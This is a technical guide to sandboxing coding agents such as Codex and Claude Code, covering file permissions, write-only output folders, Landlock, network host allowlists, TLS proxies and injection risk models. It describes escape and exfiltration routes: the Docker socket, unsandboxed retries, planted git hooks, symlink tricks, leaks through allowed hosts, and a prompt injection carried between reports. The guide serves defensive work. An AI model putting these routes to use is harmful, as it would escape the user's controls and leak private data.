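The limits do not cover programs that were already running. Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, has a background service, often with administrator rights, that accepts requests through a file called a socket. If a sandboxed command can reach the socket, it can have Docker start a container outside the sandbox with the whole disk attached. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the command then has the authority to change files that it has no permission to access directly. One incident that Commey reconstructed was an escape from Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI through such a service.

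Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket amounts to access to the computer. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages that programs use to control each other, because a command could use them to launch an application outside the sandbox.

### Default limits in Codex and Claude Code

By default, both products restrict writing much more than reading. The Codex column shows the defaults as of May 2026.

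| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Writable | Workspace and temporary folders, including `/tmp` | Working directory, a temporary folder for the user, and any folders the user adds |
| Readable | Almost everything the user can read | Most of the machine, including login keys and cloud credentials |
| Built-in file tools | In the sandbox | Under separate permission rules |
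| Windows | Has its own sandbox | Needs the Linux subsystem, WSL2 |

If Codex starts in a folder without version control, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends a read-only mode, which is right for `~/sales`. If Claude Code's sandbox is on but can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead.

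Wiesen and colleagues deliberately gave Codex wide read access. They wanted it to work with shells, Git, package managers and any other program the agent might choose, and such programs keep their libraries and settings all over the disk. A new Windows account can't normally read another user's profile folder, so the team had to add permissions for it. They rejected AppContainer, an existing Windows sandbox, because it suits applications whose needs are known in advance.

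Reading also does less direct harm than writing. A command can't destroy a file by reading it, and without network access it can't send the contents to a stranger. But the harness still sends whatever the command prints to the company that runs the model, and if the user allows even one host, a command may be able to send a login key there. The default is therefore reasonable for a command without network access but much weaker for one that has it.

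In Codex, a user can close the gap with a permission profile. This one lets commands read `~/sales` and the system files that common tools need, and nothing else:

```toml
default_permissions = "sales"

[permissions.sales.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"~/sales" = "read"
```

In Claude Code, a user can block reads of the home directory with `denyRead` and reopen the project with `allowRead`. The example in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* uses `.` as the project path, which works only in the project's own settings file. In the user's general settings, `.` means `~/.claude`, so the project stays blocked. A newer setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, blocks reads of the home directory and other places with user files without any path rules.

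Restoring an agent's access to a project directory also exposes any passwords stored there. Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, recommends using the same block of settings to deny access to `.env` and similar files. These settings don't restrict Claude Code's file-reading tool, and denying it a file takes a permission rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also applies such a rule to shell commands in the sandbox.

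### What runs outside the sandbox

Like its built-in file tools, Claude Code's MCP servers, hooks and mods run outside the sandbox. MCP servers are helper programs that give an agent more tools, such as access to a database. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain points, such as after every edit. Mods are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. According to Claude Code Docs, hooks, mods and MCP servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. In Codex, the sandbox covers built-in file operations as well as commands, but OpenAI says that MCP servers and connectors to other applications have separate controls.

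A shell command can also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to retry it outside. The user's settings determine who must approve the retry, and in one mode it runs without approval. According to Anthropic, a rule that allows a command to run without a prompt also covers the retry. A user can turn off these retries with `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false`.

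Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Some programs need this, but it is risky if a listed command runs a file from the project, because the agent could rewrite the file inside the sandbox and then run it outside with full access.

To test whether the sandbox stops the agent from reading `~/.ssh`, the user has to ask the agent to run the command. A command that the user types after `!` in Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox, so it may be able to read `~/.ssh` even if the agent can't.

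One remedy is to put the whole harness in a sandbox, including its file tools, hooks and helper programs. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which Claude Code's sandbox uses, can do this, as can a container or virtual machine. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of sandboxing a single MCP server. The harness needs its own settings and a connection to the model, so a sandbox around the whole harness must permit more access than a sandbox around only the commands it runs.

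*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes prototype tools that send an agent's commands to a separate Linux sandbox containing only the folders the user has chosen. A command can't reach the user's other files by mistake because they aren't in the sandbox. The tools work with Claude Code, Codex and the agent Pi.

### Version control and settings inside the project

Write access to a project can become access to the user's whole account if the project contains files that other programs run or take settings from. The `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's history, can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, and a configuration file that names programs to run. A sandboxed agent could add a hook that would run with the user's full access the next time the user commits from an ordinary terminal. Editor settings and the agent's own settings are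 dangerous for the same reason.

Codex keeps `.git` read-only, along with its own settings folders, `.codex` and `.agents`. If `.git` is a file pointing to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. Keeping the Git history read-only prevents the agent from damaging it, and the user may need it to undo the agent's mistakes. But `git commit` has to write to `.git`, so a commit can't finish inside the sandbox.

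Claude Code allows Git commits but blocks changes to Git's hooks and configuration. It also blocks changes to its own settings, shell startup files and the settings folders of common editors. Git treats any folder that contains the right files as a repository, whatever its name, so Claude Code also blocks writes to those files at the top level of the project. Rules that allow writing cannot override these protections.

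These limits sometimes interfere with ordinary work. In the sandbox, `git checkout` fails with the error "unable to unlink old" when switching between versions of a project that contain different copies of a protected file. The user then has to run the command in another terminal or approve a retry outside the sandbox. Claude Code's file tools follow a separate list of protected paths, and in `bypassPermissions` mode they can write even to those without asking, according to Anthropic.

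A list of protected files can only include files that someone has already recognized as dangerous to edit. Commey gives the example of editors that automatically run the copy of Python in a virtual environment. ZTAC protects these environments by looking for the files that make a folder a virtual environment. Other files can't go on the list because the agent has to edit them to do its job. An agent that fixes a build script or a test has to change code that the programmer will run later, so determining whether the change is safe requires a review.

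Giving an agent read-only access to the project avoids all of this. The sales agent can't plant a hook in `~/sales`, although it could still leave a harmful script in its output folder.

### One folder in a shared repository

Suppose a company keeps its sales, payroll and website projects in one repository, `company/`, and the agent needs only `company/sales`. If the user starts the agent in that folder, the default limits let it read the other two folders but not write to them. A Codex profile can deny access to `company/` but allow access to `company/sales`, because the more specific rule takes precedence.

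However, the repository's `.git` folder holds every committed version of every file. If the agent can read it, `git show HEAD:payroll/salaries.csv` prints the salaries without opening the payroll folder. The user could deny access to `.git` as well, but then the agent couldn't read the sales files' history. A safer choice is to copy `company/sales` outside the repository, let the agent work on the copy, and then move the changes back.

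The sales code may also use a library from another folder in the repository. The agent then needs permission to read that folder, but it rarely needs permission to change it.

By contrast, OpenAI's published configuration for its own staff lets Codex write anywhere in `~/development`, where a programmer may keep every project. This saves the user from approving each new folder, but a mistaken delete command could remove several projects. The documented protection for `.git` covers the one directly inside each writable folder, so it seems not to protect the repositories of projects in subfolders.

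### Compilers and caches outside the project

Almost every program needs files from outside its project. The sales scripts need Python, its libraries, fonts for the charts and probably the system's time-zone data. Codex's `:minimal` setting covers the system files that common tools need, but many people install Python in their home directory. If a user blocks the home directory except for `~/sales`, Python installed there won't start. The user has to make its folder readable too, which is usually harmless because the folder contains public software.

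Write access is harder to grant safely. Package managers cache downloads, and compilers cache partial results to speed up the next build. If the sandbox blocks writes to these cache folders, the program may run more slowly or fail. Anthropic recommends making the specific folder writable rather than running the program outside the sandbox. It warns against allowing writes to shell startup files or to folders containing programs that the user runs by name, because a file changed there would later run with the user's full access.

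A shared cache carries a smaller version of the same risk. If a malicious package changes a compiled library in the cache, another project may later use that library outside any sandbox. The user can avoid this by giving the agent a separate cache in a temporary folder. Many tools have an environment variable for this, such as `PIP_CACHE_DIR` for Python packages and `MPLCONFIGDIR` for the charting library Matplotlib. The first run takes longer because the cache is empty, but the user can delete the folder when the report is done.

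## An output folder the agent can write but not read

The sales agent cannot change anything in `~/sales`, so it needs another place to save its report. It can create files in `~/sales-report` but not read them. Few tools offer this permission directly, because their makers usually assume that a program that can change a file can also read it.

Write-only access to a folder lets a program create files there and put data in them, but not read any file or list the file names. A setting called "write" usually permits much more.

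| Operation | Does the sales agent need it in `~/sales-report`? |
|---|---|
| Create a file under an unused name | Yes |
| Write data to a file it has just created | Yes |
| Append data to the end of an older file | No, unless it keeps a log |
| Overwrite or shorten an older file | No |
| Delete a file | No |
| Rename a file | Only if its programs save through a temporary file |
| List the names in the folder | No |
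| Read the contents of a file | Only to check its own work |

A user who mainly fears losing old reports should deny the agent permission to overwrite, delete or rename files. Denying permission to read and list files doesn't prevent that loss, but it matters a lot if the old reports are confidential.

### Two clients' reports in one folder

Suppose a consultant works for two competing shops, Alder and Birch. On Monday, an agent analyses Alder's sales and saves a report in `~/reports`. On Tuesday, the consultant starts a new run for Birch, and this agent saves its report in the same folder.

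If the agent working for Birch on Tuesday can read the folder, it may open Monday's report for Alder to copy the layout. Alder's profit margin would then be in its input, and it could present that figure to Birch as typical for the sector. This leak requires no attacker, but if the agent also has network access, a malicious package could send Alder's whole report to a stranger.

Monday's report might also contain a prompt injection. Suppose one of Alder's customers wrote a comment telling any AI system to recommend a certain supplier, and Monday's agent quoted the comment in an appendix. Tuesday's agent could read the appendix and recommend that supplier to Birch, although the attacker never had access to Birch's data.

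Write-only access to `~/reports` prevents both, but only for text that passes through that folder. Alder's original data may be in `~/clients/alder`, and by default Codex and Claude Code let commands read most of the disk. Text can also pass between sessions through temporary folders. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the built-in `:workspace` profile allows writing in the system's temporary directories, and Anthropic gives sandboxed commands a temporary directory that belongs to the user, not to one session. A note that Monday's run leaves in such a folder may still be there on Tuesday. The consultant could also expose Alder's figures by resuming Monday's session for Birch's report, since the old conversation contains them.

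In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula described a one-way flow like this in a security model for the US Air Force. The model gives every program and file a level, such as confidential or secret. A program may read at its own level or below and write at its own level or above, so information can only move up. The model also has a separate kind of access, called "append", for changing a file without seeing it. Write-only access treats the consultant's old reports as if they were one level above the agent.

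Bell and LaPadula's model protects secrecy but not accuracy. A low-level program may damage a higher-level file that it can't see, and Tuesday's agent could replace Monday's report without knowing it existed. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model reverses the rules to protect accuracy, so a less trusted program may not write to files that more trusted programs rely on. Applied strictly, it would forbid the agent from writing the sales report, because a more trusted user relies on it. Bell and LaPadula's rules would also stop an agent that has read private sales figures from requesting exchange rates from a public host.

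### Mechanisms that separate writing from reading

On Unix systems, including Linux and macOS, a folder has separate permissions for listing its contents (`r`), adding, renaming or deleting files (`w`) and accessing files by name (`x`). A folder with `w` and `x` but not `r` is called a drop box. macOS puts one in each user's Public folder so that other users of the same Mac can leave files there.

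A drop box is meant to restrict other accounts, but an agent normally runs under the user's own account and could restore the missing read permission with `chmod u+r ~/sales-report`. Running the agent under a separate account prevents this, because only the folder's owner or an administrator can change its permissions. However, the agent's account then owns the reports it creates, so a later run under that account can open an earlier report if it guesses the name. The agent can also delete files whose names it knows.

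A program can also receive a single file that is already open for writing only. The shell does this for the command `python summary.py > report.txt`. But if the agent proposes that command, the shell runs with the agent's access, and the redirection doesn't restrict the agent. The user or the harness has to open the file outside the sandbox and pass in the file descriptor. This works with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own access, because Landlock's rules don't apply to files that were open before the restrictions began. On Linux, a process can try to reopen such a file for reading through the `/proc` folder, so the sandbox must also deny read access to the file.

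A Landlock policy can let an agent create ordinary files in a folder and open them for writing without letting it list the folder or read the files. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, lists these as separate rights, along with rights to shorten a file and to delete or rename one. Changing the folder's Unix permissions doesn't get around the policy, because both Landlock and the ordinary permissions must allow an operation.

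Landlock has no append-only right, so an agent allowed to write new reports can also open an old one by name and overwrite it. Withholding the right to truncate files stops most programs from saving over an existing report, because they empty the old file first. But a program can skip that step and replace the contents in place. Salaün strongly recommends granting the write and truncate rights together or not at all.

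An agent might also try to move an old report into a folder it can read. Landlock blocks any move between folders that would give a file more access than it had before. An output folder should be a "sinkhole", the documentation's term for a folder that files can enter but not leave. The documentation advises developers to avoid creating sinkholes, which is good advice for most programs.

Deno, a program that runs JavaScript, has separate `--allow-read` and `--allow-write` flags. A script run with only `--allow-write=sales-report` can create, overwrite and delete files in that folder but not read them. The flags don't restrict other programs that the script starts, and the sales scripts would need rewriting in JavaScript.

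A broker, a program outside the sandbox that accepts finished files, gives the most precise control. The agent sends the contents through a pipe, and the broker chooses a name and saves the file. The broker can limit the file's size, refuse to overwrite existing files, and reply only that it has received the file. However, someone has to write and maintain the broker and give the agent a tool for using it.

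| Mechanism | Can it allow writing without reading? | Can the agent overwrite older files? | Can the agent test for a name it guesses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop box, separate account for the agent | Yes, except for files that account owns | Yes, files that account owns | Yes |
| File opened in advance for writing only | Yes, for that file | No | No |
| Landlock | Yes | Yes, if it may write to files | Yes |
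| Deno | Yes, for scripts in Deno | Yes | Yes |
| Broker | Yes | Only if the broker allows it | Only if the broker's replies reveal it |
| Container mount | No | Yes, if writable | Yes |

A container mount makes one of the user's folders available inside a container. Docker and bubblewrap can mount a folder as read-write or read-only, but not write-only. Unix permissions still apply inside a container, so a drop box could work there. But programs in a Docker container run as the administrator by default, and the administrator can normally ignore those permissions.

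### What "write" includes in Codex and Claude Code

Codex can't express write-only access, because `write` includes reading and `deny` blocks both. If two rules name the same path, `deny` takes precedence.

Claude Code's file tools also link reading and writing. According to Anthropic, a rule that allows editing a path also allows reading it, and a rule that denies reading a path also blocks editing and writing there with these tools, even if the file doesn't exist yet. Anthropic says this is because the tools change content that Claude has to be able to read back. Claude Opus 4.6 and older models must always read a file before editing it, while newer models can skip this if they could have read the file without asking the user.

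For shell commands, Claude Code's sandbox has one list of folders they can write to (`allowWrite`) and another of folders they can't read (`denyRead`). Whether putting `~/sales-report` on both lists makes it write-only may depend on the operating system. Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, has separate rules for reading and writing. Bubblewrap, the Linux sandbox, commonly hides a folder by mounting an empty one over it, in which case a report saved there might never reach the real folder. Saving a dummy file before relying on this setup would show whether it works.

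Even if both lists work together, Claude Code's file-reading tool needs its own permission rule, and that rule also blocks the writing tool. So the agent would have to create every report by running a command.

### Programs that read, rename or list their output

Some programs can't save a file without read access to it. Adding a sheet to an existing workbook requires reading the workbook, and a database reads its own file constantly. Other programs never read what they write but still try to open the file for both reading and writing, which fails in a write-only folder.

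Many programs save a document by writing a temporary file and then renaming it over the old version, which keeps the old version intact if the computer crashes during the save. Landlock uses the same right for renaming and deleting files, so a policy that allows this way of saving also lets the agent delete any old report whose name it knows.

A program that can't list a folder can't find the next free name, such as `report-7.pdf`, or collect all the charts with `*.png`. The sales scripts may collect charts this way if they combine them into one document.

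The biggest drawback is probably that the agent can't check its work. A script can run without errors and still produce a chart with overlapping labels or an empty page. An agent that can open the file may notice these problems and fix them, but with write-only access it can only report that the script finished.

The agent may also overwrite an earlier report by accident. If Monday's and Tuesday's agents both choose the name `report.pdf`, Alder's report is lost before the consultant has opened it. A program can prevent this by creating a file only if the name is free, which Python does with the file mode `x`. But if the name is taken, the program gets the error "File exists", so Tuesday's agent could try `alder-report.pdf` and learn that Alder is a client.

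Even if these errors are blocked, an agent that guesses a file's name can find out whether the file exists, how large it is and when it was last changed. Salaün warns that Landlock currently can't restrict `stat`, the system call that returns this information. Random file names make guessing impractical.

### A fresh folder for each run

Giving each run its own empty folder avoids most of these problems. The agent can read and write there, so it can check its charts, rename temporary files and list what it has made. It can't read earlier reports because they are stored elsewhere.

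Codex can enforce this even if all the reports are under `~/reports`. One rule denies access to `~/reports`, and a narrower rule allows writing in `~/reports/birch-tuesday`. On Windows, the weaker of Codex's two sandboxes can't enforce every such combination, and OpenAI says Codex rejects policies it can't enforce.

A fresh folder is better for the consultant than write-only access because it protects Alder's report from being read or overwritten and still lets ordinary programs work. A malicious package that arrives late in Tuesday's run could read Birch's finished report, which write-only access might have prevented, but the package could normally read Birch's sales data anyway.

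The output folder must outlast the run, and in a sandbox it may not. By default, ai-jail, a sandboxing tool for coding agents, keeps only the files in the current project directory, so the user has to list any other folder that should be kept. The agent can also write to the home directory and `/tmp`, but those files disappear when the sandbox closes. The agent can't detect this from inside the sandbox, so it could truthfully say that it saved the sales report in the home directory, and the user would find nothing there.

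### Moving finished files out of a scratch folder

A user who wants to keep all reports in one folder can give the agent a private scratch folder and let a trusted script move the finished files. The script is trusted because the user wrote or checked it and the agent can't change it.

1. The script creates an empty scratch folder and starts the agent with no access to `~/sales-report`.
2. The agent writes its report in the scratch folder, reads it back and corrects it.
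3. The script stops every process that the agent started.
4. It copies ordinary files of the expected types to `~/sales-report`, under new names that don't replace anything.
5. It deletes the scratch folder.

Stopping the processes matters because an agent's work can continue after its final message. Anthropic says that a background command started from the main conversation keeps running after Claude's final response, with no time limit in an ordinary terminal session. Such a command could change a file after the script checks it but before the script copies it.

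The script must also ignore symbolic links, or it could become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. It runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access, while the agent controls the contents of the scratch folder. If the agent leaves a link called `chart.png` that points to `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a script that follows links would copy the user's login key into the report folder, which the user might then email to a client.

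*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox with a similar transfer built in. It captures a command's file changes in a separate layer and leaves the real files untouched. When the command ends, the sandbox applies the changes, discards them, or keeps them for inspection. One version can also limit the layer's size, so a faulty script can't fill the disk. The sandbox adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time, and Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran in it unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

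Capturing a command's changes doesn't hide old reports from it, because the command can read the captured files merged with the real ones. The user must still deny the command access to the old reports.

Another way, based on Landlock's rules for moving files, is to give the agent full access to a scratch folder on the same disk, but in `~/sales-report` only the rights to create ordinary files and to move files between folders. The agent should then be able to move a finished report into `~/sales-report` but not open, replace or delete anything there. It couldn't move symbolic links in, because creating those requires a separate right. This is the closest Landlock comes to a create-only folder, although programs couldn't save directly in it.

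### Opening a report from an agent

Write-only access restricts what an agent can learn from the output folder, but not what it can put there. OpenAI warns that other tools or users may later run the agent's files outside the sandbox that limited the agent. For example, the user might run the agent's `refresh.sh` script next month.

Some documents can also send data out when a person opens them. Suppose a malicious package adds a picture to an HTML version of the sales report and puts the year's total in the picture's web address. When the user opens the report, the browser requests the picture and so sends the total to the attacker's server. This works even if the agent had no network access, because the browser has its own. Spreadsheet formulas can also request web addresses, though spreadsheet programs often prompt the user first.

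Passing a report to another agent brings back the danger of planted text. If the consultant asks Wednesday's agent to update Monday's report, that agent has to read the appendix that contains the customer's comment. Sandlock can divide a task into stages that each have different access and pass data in one direction. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that this limits what each stage can reach but not the content it passes on, so a stage that an attacker controls can still influence the next one.

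The transfer script can lower these risks by accepting only simple formats, such as PNG images for the charts and plain text for the summary. An image viewer or text editor won't normally run anything in these files or contact a server. If the user needs a spreadsheet, opening it with macros and external links turned off is safer. The user also has to compare the totals with the original data, since an agent can write a wrong number in any format.

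## Network access: none, named hosts or unrestricted

The sales report needs only the exchange rates at `rates.example.org` from the internet. The harness's connection to the model is separate, and the commands that the harness starts don't use it. For many tasks, those commands need no network access.

In Willison's prototype tools, the agent program connects to its model as usual, but the Linux sandbox for its commands has no network access unless the user starts it with the `--proxy` option.

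If the model runs on the user's own computer, the harness doesn't need internet access. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* recommends blocking the tools' network access in this case, because agents running Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to contact made-up Alibaba Cloud addresses. According to the guide, nobody outside Alibaba knows why, but the block works whatever the reason, since a model can't open a connection without its tools.

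If the whole harness runs in a sandbox, the sandbox has to allow the model provider's hosts, and every command inside can reach them too. The sandboxing tool airlock allows only `api.openai.com` and `auth.openai.com` when it runs Codex this way. A similar tool, deer, allows seven hosts by default for Claude Code, including GitHub and a package registry (*Network & Auth Proxy*).

Agents may also have web tools that use neither route. According to Claude Code Docs, the sandbox's host list doesn't limit WebFetch, Claude Code's built-in tool for reading web pages. Codex has a web search that works even when its commands are offline. By default, it returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for an attacker to get text to the agent. A user who wants an agent to read nothing from the web has to turn these tools off separately.

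### The three settings

| Setting | What the agent's commands can reach | How to get it in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | No other computer | Leave command network access off |
| Named hosts | Hosts on a list, through a proxy | Turn on network access and the network proxy |
| Unrestricted | Any host the user's computer can reach | Turn on network access only |

A proxy is a program that forwards other programs' network traffic and can block it. In Codex, network access and the proxy are separate settings, and turning on one doesn't turn on the other. A user who wants to allow only `rates.example.org`, but turns on network access and forgets the proxy, gives the agent unrestricted access. The sales report works just as well, so the mistake is easy to miss.

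Small differences in the rules for host names also matter. In Codex, `example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches hosts below it such as `api.example.com`, and `**.example.com` matches both. A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it.

Codex's local commands start with no network access. Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of allowed hosts, and the user's permission mode determines what happens when a command needs a host that isn't on the list. GitHub limits its Copilot cloud agent with a firewall and a recommended list of allowed hosts. By contrast, Cursor gives its cloud agent internet access by default and lets it run every terminal command without asking. Cursor warns that attackers could trick this agent into uploading code to a malicious website.

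### How a host allowlist works

Suppose `summary.py` requests today's rates from `https://rates.example.org/latest`, and that is the only host on the list.

1. Before the command starts, the sandbox removes its direct routes to the network. On Linux, it can give the command a private set of network connections that lead nowhere.
2. The harness sets environment variables that tell programs to send their web requests to a proxy outside the sandbox.
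3. Python asks the proxy to connect it to `rates.example.org`.
4. The proxy compares this name with the list. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses the connection or the harness asks the user.
5. If the name is there, the proxy finds the host's address, connects to it, and passes data in both directions.
6. Python and the host set up encryption over this connection, so the proxy can't read what they exchange.

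The protection depends on removing direct routes to the network. OpenAI's first sandbox for Windows relied on environment variables, which a program could ignore. In the later version, according to InfoQ (2026), Codex creates two Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and firewall rules control what each account can reach. On Linux, traffic from Claude Code's sandbox can reach the proxy only through a small relay program, `socat`, so a command that ignores the variables cannot send data out.

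Even a harmless program can't reach the network if it ignores the proxy variables. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users describe "network unreachable" errors in Codex cloud even though they had turned on internet access. One reply explains that requests from Node, a program that runs JavaScript, have to use the proxy variable. A user who doesn't know this could think the host list is wrong and might well switch to unrestricted access.

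Some setups let through traffic they should block. InsiderLLM's guide reports a test of a common Linux method, a service file for one user with a setting that is supposed to cut off the network. The setting let all traffic through without an error. So besides confirming that the allowed host works, the user should have the agent run a command that contacts a host outside the list and check that the command fails.

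### Encrypted traffic

Nearly all web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses. A proxy that doesn't decrypt this traffic can see the host name the program asked for and how much data passes, but little else.

| Part of a request | Example | Encryption left intact | Proxy decrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host name | `rates.example.org` | As the program stated it | Readable |
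| Method, the kind of request | `GET` to fetch, `POST` to submit | Hidden | Readable |
| Path | `/latest` | Hidden | Readable |
| Contents and access keys | A form, a file, a password | Hidden | Readable |

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the host name the program gives it. Many unrelated websites share servers, and the host name inside the encrypted request can differ from the one the proxy sees. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the list, and recommends that users who need a stronger guarantee use a proxy that decrypts traffic.

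To decrypt traffic, a proxy has to stand in for the real host. It presents its own certificate in place of the one that proves the host's identity, and programs accept it only if the user has installed the proxy's signing certificate in the sandbox. The proxy then has one encrypted connection to the program and another to the host, and it can read each request that passes between them.

This allows much narrower grants, such as a rule that lets the sales agent send only `GET` requests for `/latest` at `rates.example.org`. In NVIDIA's tutorial for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, the default policy allows reading from GitHub but not writing to it. When the user asks Claude to upload a script, the proxy blocks the request before it reaches GitHub. If the proxy had checked only the host name, the GitHub access token Claude had just asked for would have been enough to upload the script.

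Codex cloud, which runs Codex in OpenAI-managed containers, can limit requests to the methods `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. These methods are meant for retrieving information, so the limit blocks ordinary uploads. But the sales agent could still put figures in the URL it requests. Restricting requests to an exact path leaves far less room for this than restricting the method.

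The delay from checking messages is too small to matter. When Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock with a supervising program checking every message, a 256-byte message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, while a request to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. The larger problem is that the proxy handles passwords and private data in readable form, so a flaw in it could expose all of them. Some programs also keep their own list of acceptable certificates and can't connect through the proxy. And someone has to find out which paths each service uses and keep the rules current.

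A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't check the HTTP method of an encrypted request, so it has to either allow the request or block it unchecked. *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.3*, a published copy of Codex's proxy, blocks encrypted requests in its read-only mode unless the user has turned on decryption. Blocking is safer, but it also stops the agent from reading over encrypted connections, which may confuse the user.

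### Address lookups

To contact a host by name, a program needs the host's numeric address, which is looked up in the domain name system (DNS). The lookup sends the name to servers elsewhere on the internet, so it is itself a small outgoing message. If the proxy checks each name against the list and then does all the lookups itself, commands in the sandbox don't need to send any. Some tools don't block these lookups. Willison's *5 posts tagged “codex-cli”* describes httpjail, an experimental filter for a single program's web requests, which permits all DNS traffic by default.

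A hostname's owner can also change the address it points to at any time. It may point to a public server when the proxy checks it and to a machine on the user's home network a second later, much as a symbolic link can change after a harness has approved it. Codex looks up each name before allowing it, and blocks the connection if the lookup fails or the address isn't public. OpenAI says this reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the connection might use a different address from the one Codex checked.

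Sandlock looks up every host once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps those addresses for the whole run. This closes the gap but rules out entries like `*.example.com`, because Sandlock can't look up an unknown number of names in advance. A service that moves to a new address during a long run would presumably become unreachable. Wang and Zheng point out that one address may serve both a legitimate service and something an attacker controls, which is one reason Sandlock can check methods and paths.

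### Services on the same computer

A command may also connect to services on the user's computer or local network, such as a database, a printer or a company's internal website. These often accept requests without a password because their owners assume that no stranger can reach them. Some have internet access, so a command that can use them may be able to send data out through them even if it has no permission to connect to the internet itself.

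Codex's proxy blocks local and private addresses by default, even when a host on the list resolves to one. A programmer testing a website on the same machine needs an exception, and can allow either one local address or all of them. OpenAI's documentation advises the wider setting only for people who intend wider access. OpenAI's published configuration for its own staff uses the wider setting, with a comment that it lets Codex interact with the local machine.

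Programs on one computer can also communicate through Unix sockets, such as Docker's, which involve no host name or address. Codex's proxy allows no Unix sockets until the user lists them. Claude Code on Linux needs an optional component to block them, and according to Anthropic the sandbox starts even without it. Anyone who relies on the host list there should check that the component is installed.

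### "Only trusted hosts are allowed, so data cannot leave"

This argument is common and sounds reasonable. It needs two premises:

1. The agent's commands can't send data anywhere except to the hosts on the list.
2. Nobody untrustworthy can read what arrives at those hosts.

With direct routes removed and local services blocked, the first premise is close to true. The second is false for many popular hosts. A user may list a code-hosting site because they have good reason to trust the company that runs it, but the argument holds only if they can also trust everyone who uses the site. Millions of strangers have accounts there, and the site exists so that people can upload things for others to read.

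Vendors warn that network access can let data leak. Anthropic warns in its documentation that allowing a broad host such as `github.com` can create a path for data to leave. OpenAI lists the loss of code and secrets among the risks of giving Codex cloud internet access, and advises users to allow only the hosts and methods they need. GitHub says that its firewall for the Copilot agent exists to reduce data leaks, but the firewall always allows some hosts that the agent needs in order to work with GitHub.

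Both attacks that got past Commey's full prototype went through an allowed server, and *DelegateGuard*'s proof covers the same kind of leak.

Ready-made lists make the problem worse. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex cloud contains about 70 hosts that programmers use to download software. It saves a lot of trial and error, but it includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `bitbucket.org` and `sourceforge.net`, which all host material from the public. Using the preset for the sales report would add about 70 hosts to a job that needs only one.

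A host list is still worth having. It stops a malicious package or an injected instruction from sending data to the attacker's own server. It also sends all traffic through the proxy, which can log it. A well-chosen host can also keep leaked data from reaching the attacker. If `rates.example.org` only publishes exchange rates and has no user accounts, figures leaked to it would reach its operator's records but probably not the customer who planted the instruction. When adding a host, it helps to ask who could read what a command sends there.

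OpenAI's configuration for its staff blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar hosts. The approval requirement provides most of the protection against such sites, because there are far too many to list.

### File limits and network limits

Anthropic says that a sandbox must limit both file and network access to be effective, because an agent can use a gap in one limit to get around the other. For example, the default read access to most of the disk is far more dangerous when the agent also has network access.

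File access can also lead to network access. If an offline agent writes a script like `refresh.sh` and the user runs it, the script has the user's network connection. An agent that could edit its harness's settings could add hosts to its list of allowed hosts for the next session. So a user who has turned off the network still has to consider where the agent can write. Adding a host also means reviewing what the agent can read.

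### The lethal trifecta

File access and network access can't be judged separately, so some security advice covers combinations. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three things an agent should not have together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to steal the data. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent may follow it by collecting the private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

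Willison sets such a blunt rule because neither models nor filters stop every injected instruction. That is still true, although models have become much harder to mislead since his essay appeared in June 2025. The essay also lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. Users who combine tools from different makers have no vendor to do this for them.

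The combination can also appear in a single tool. Willison's example is a GitHub tool that could read the user's private code, publish changes, and read public bug reports, which anyone can write.

The sales agent reads private figures and customers' comments, so whether it has the whole trifecta depends on its network access. It does if `github.com` is on the list, but not if it has no network access. If the list contains only `rates.example.org`, the answer is less clear, because leaked data would still have to reach someone who wants it. The trifecta is useful for noticing danger, but it doesn't measure how easily data could get out.

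### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under human supervision or with some other reliable check. Meta describes three ways to comply for an agent that handles email. The agent could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

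Property C is wider than Willison's third condition because it includes changing things. An injected instruction to delete the project is harmful even if no data leaves. But nearly every useful agent changes something. If the rule is taken literally, an offline agent that reads customers' comments and private figures would need supervision just to save its report. Meta presumably means more serious changes, since the rule is meant to avoid the worst consequences, but Meta doesn't say which changes count.

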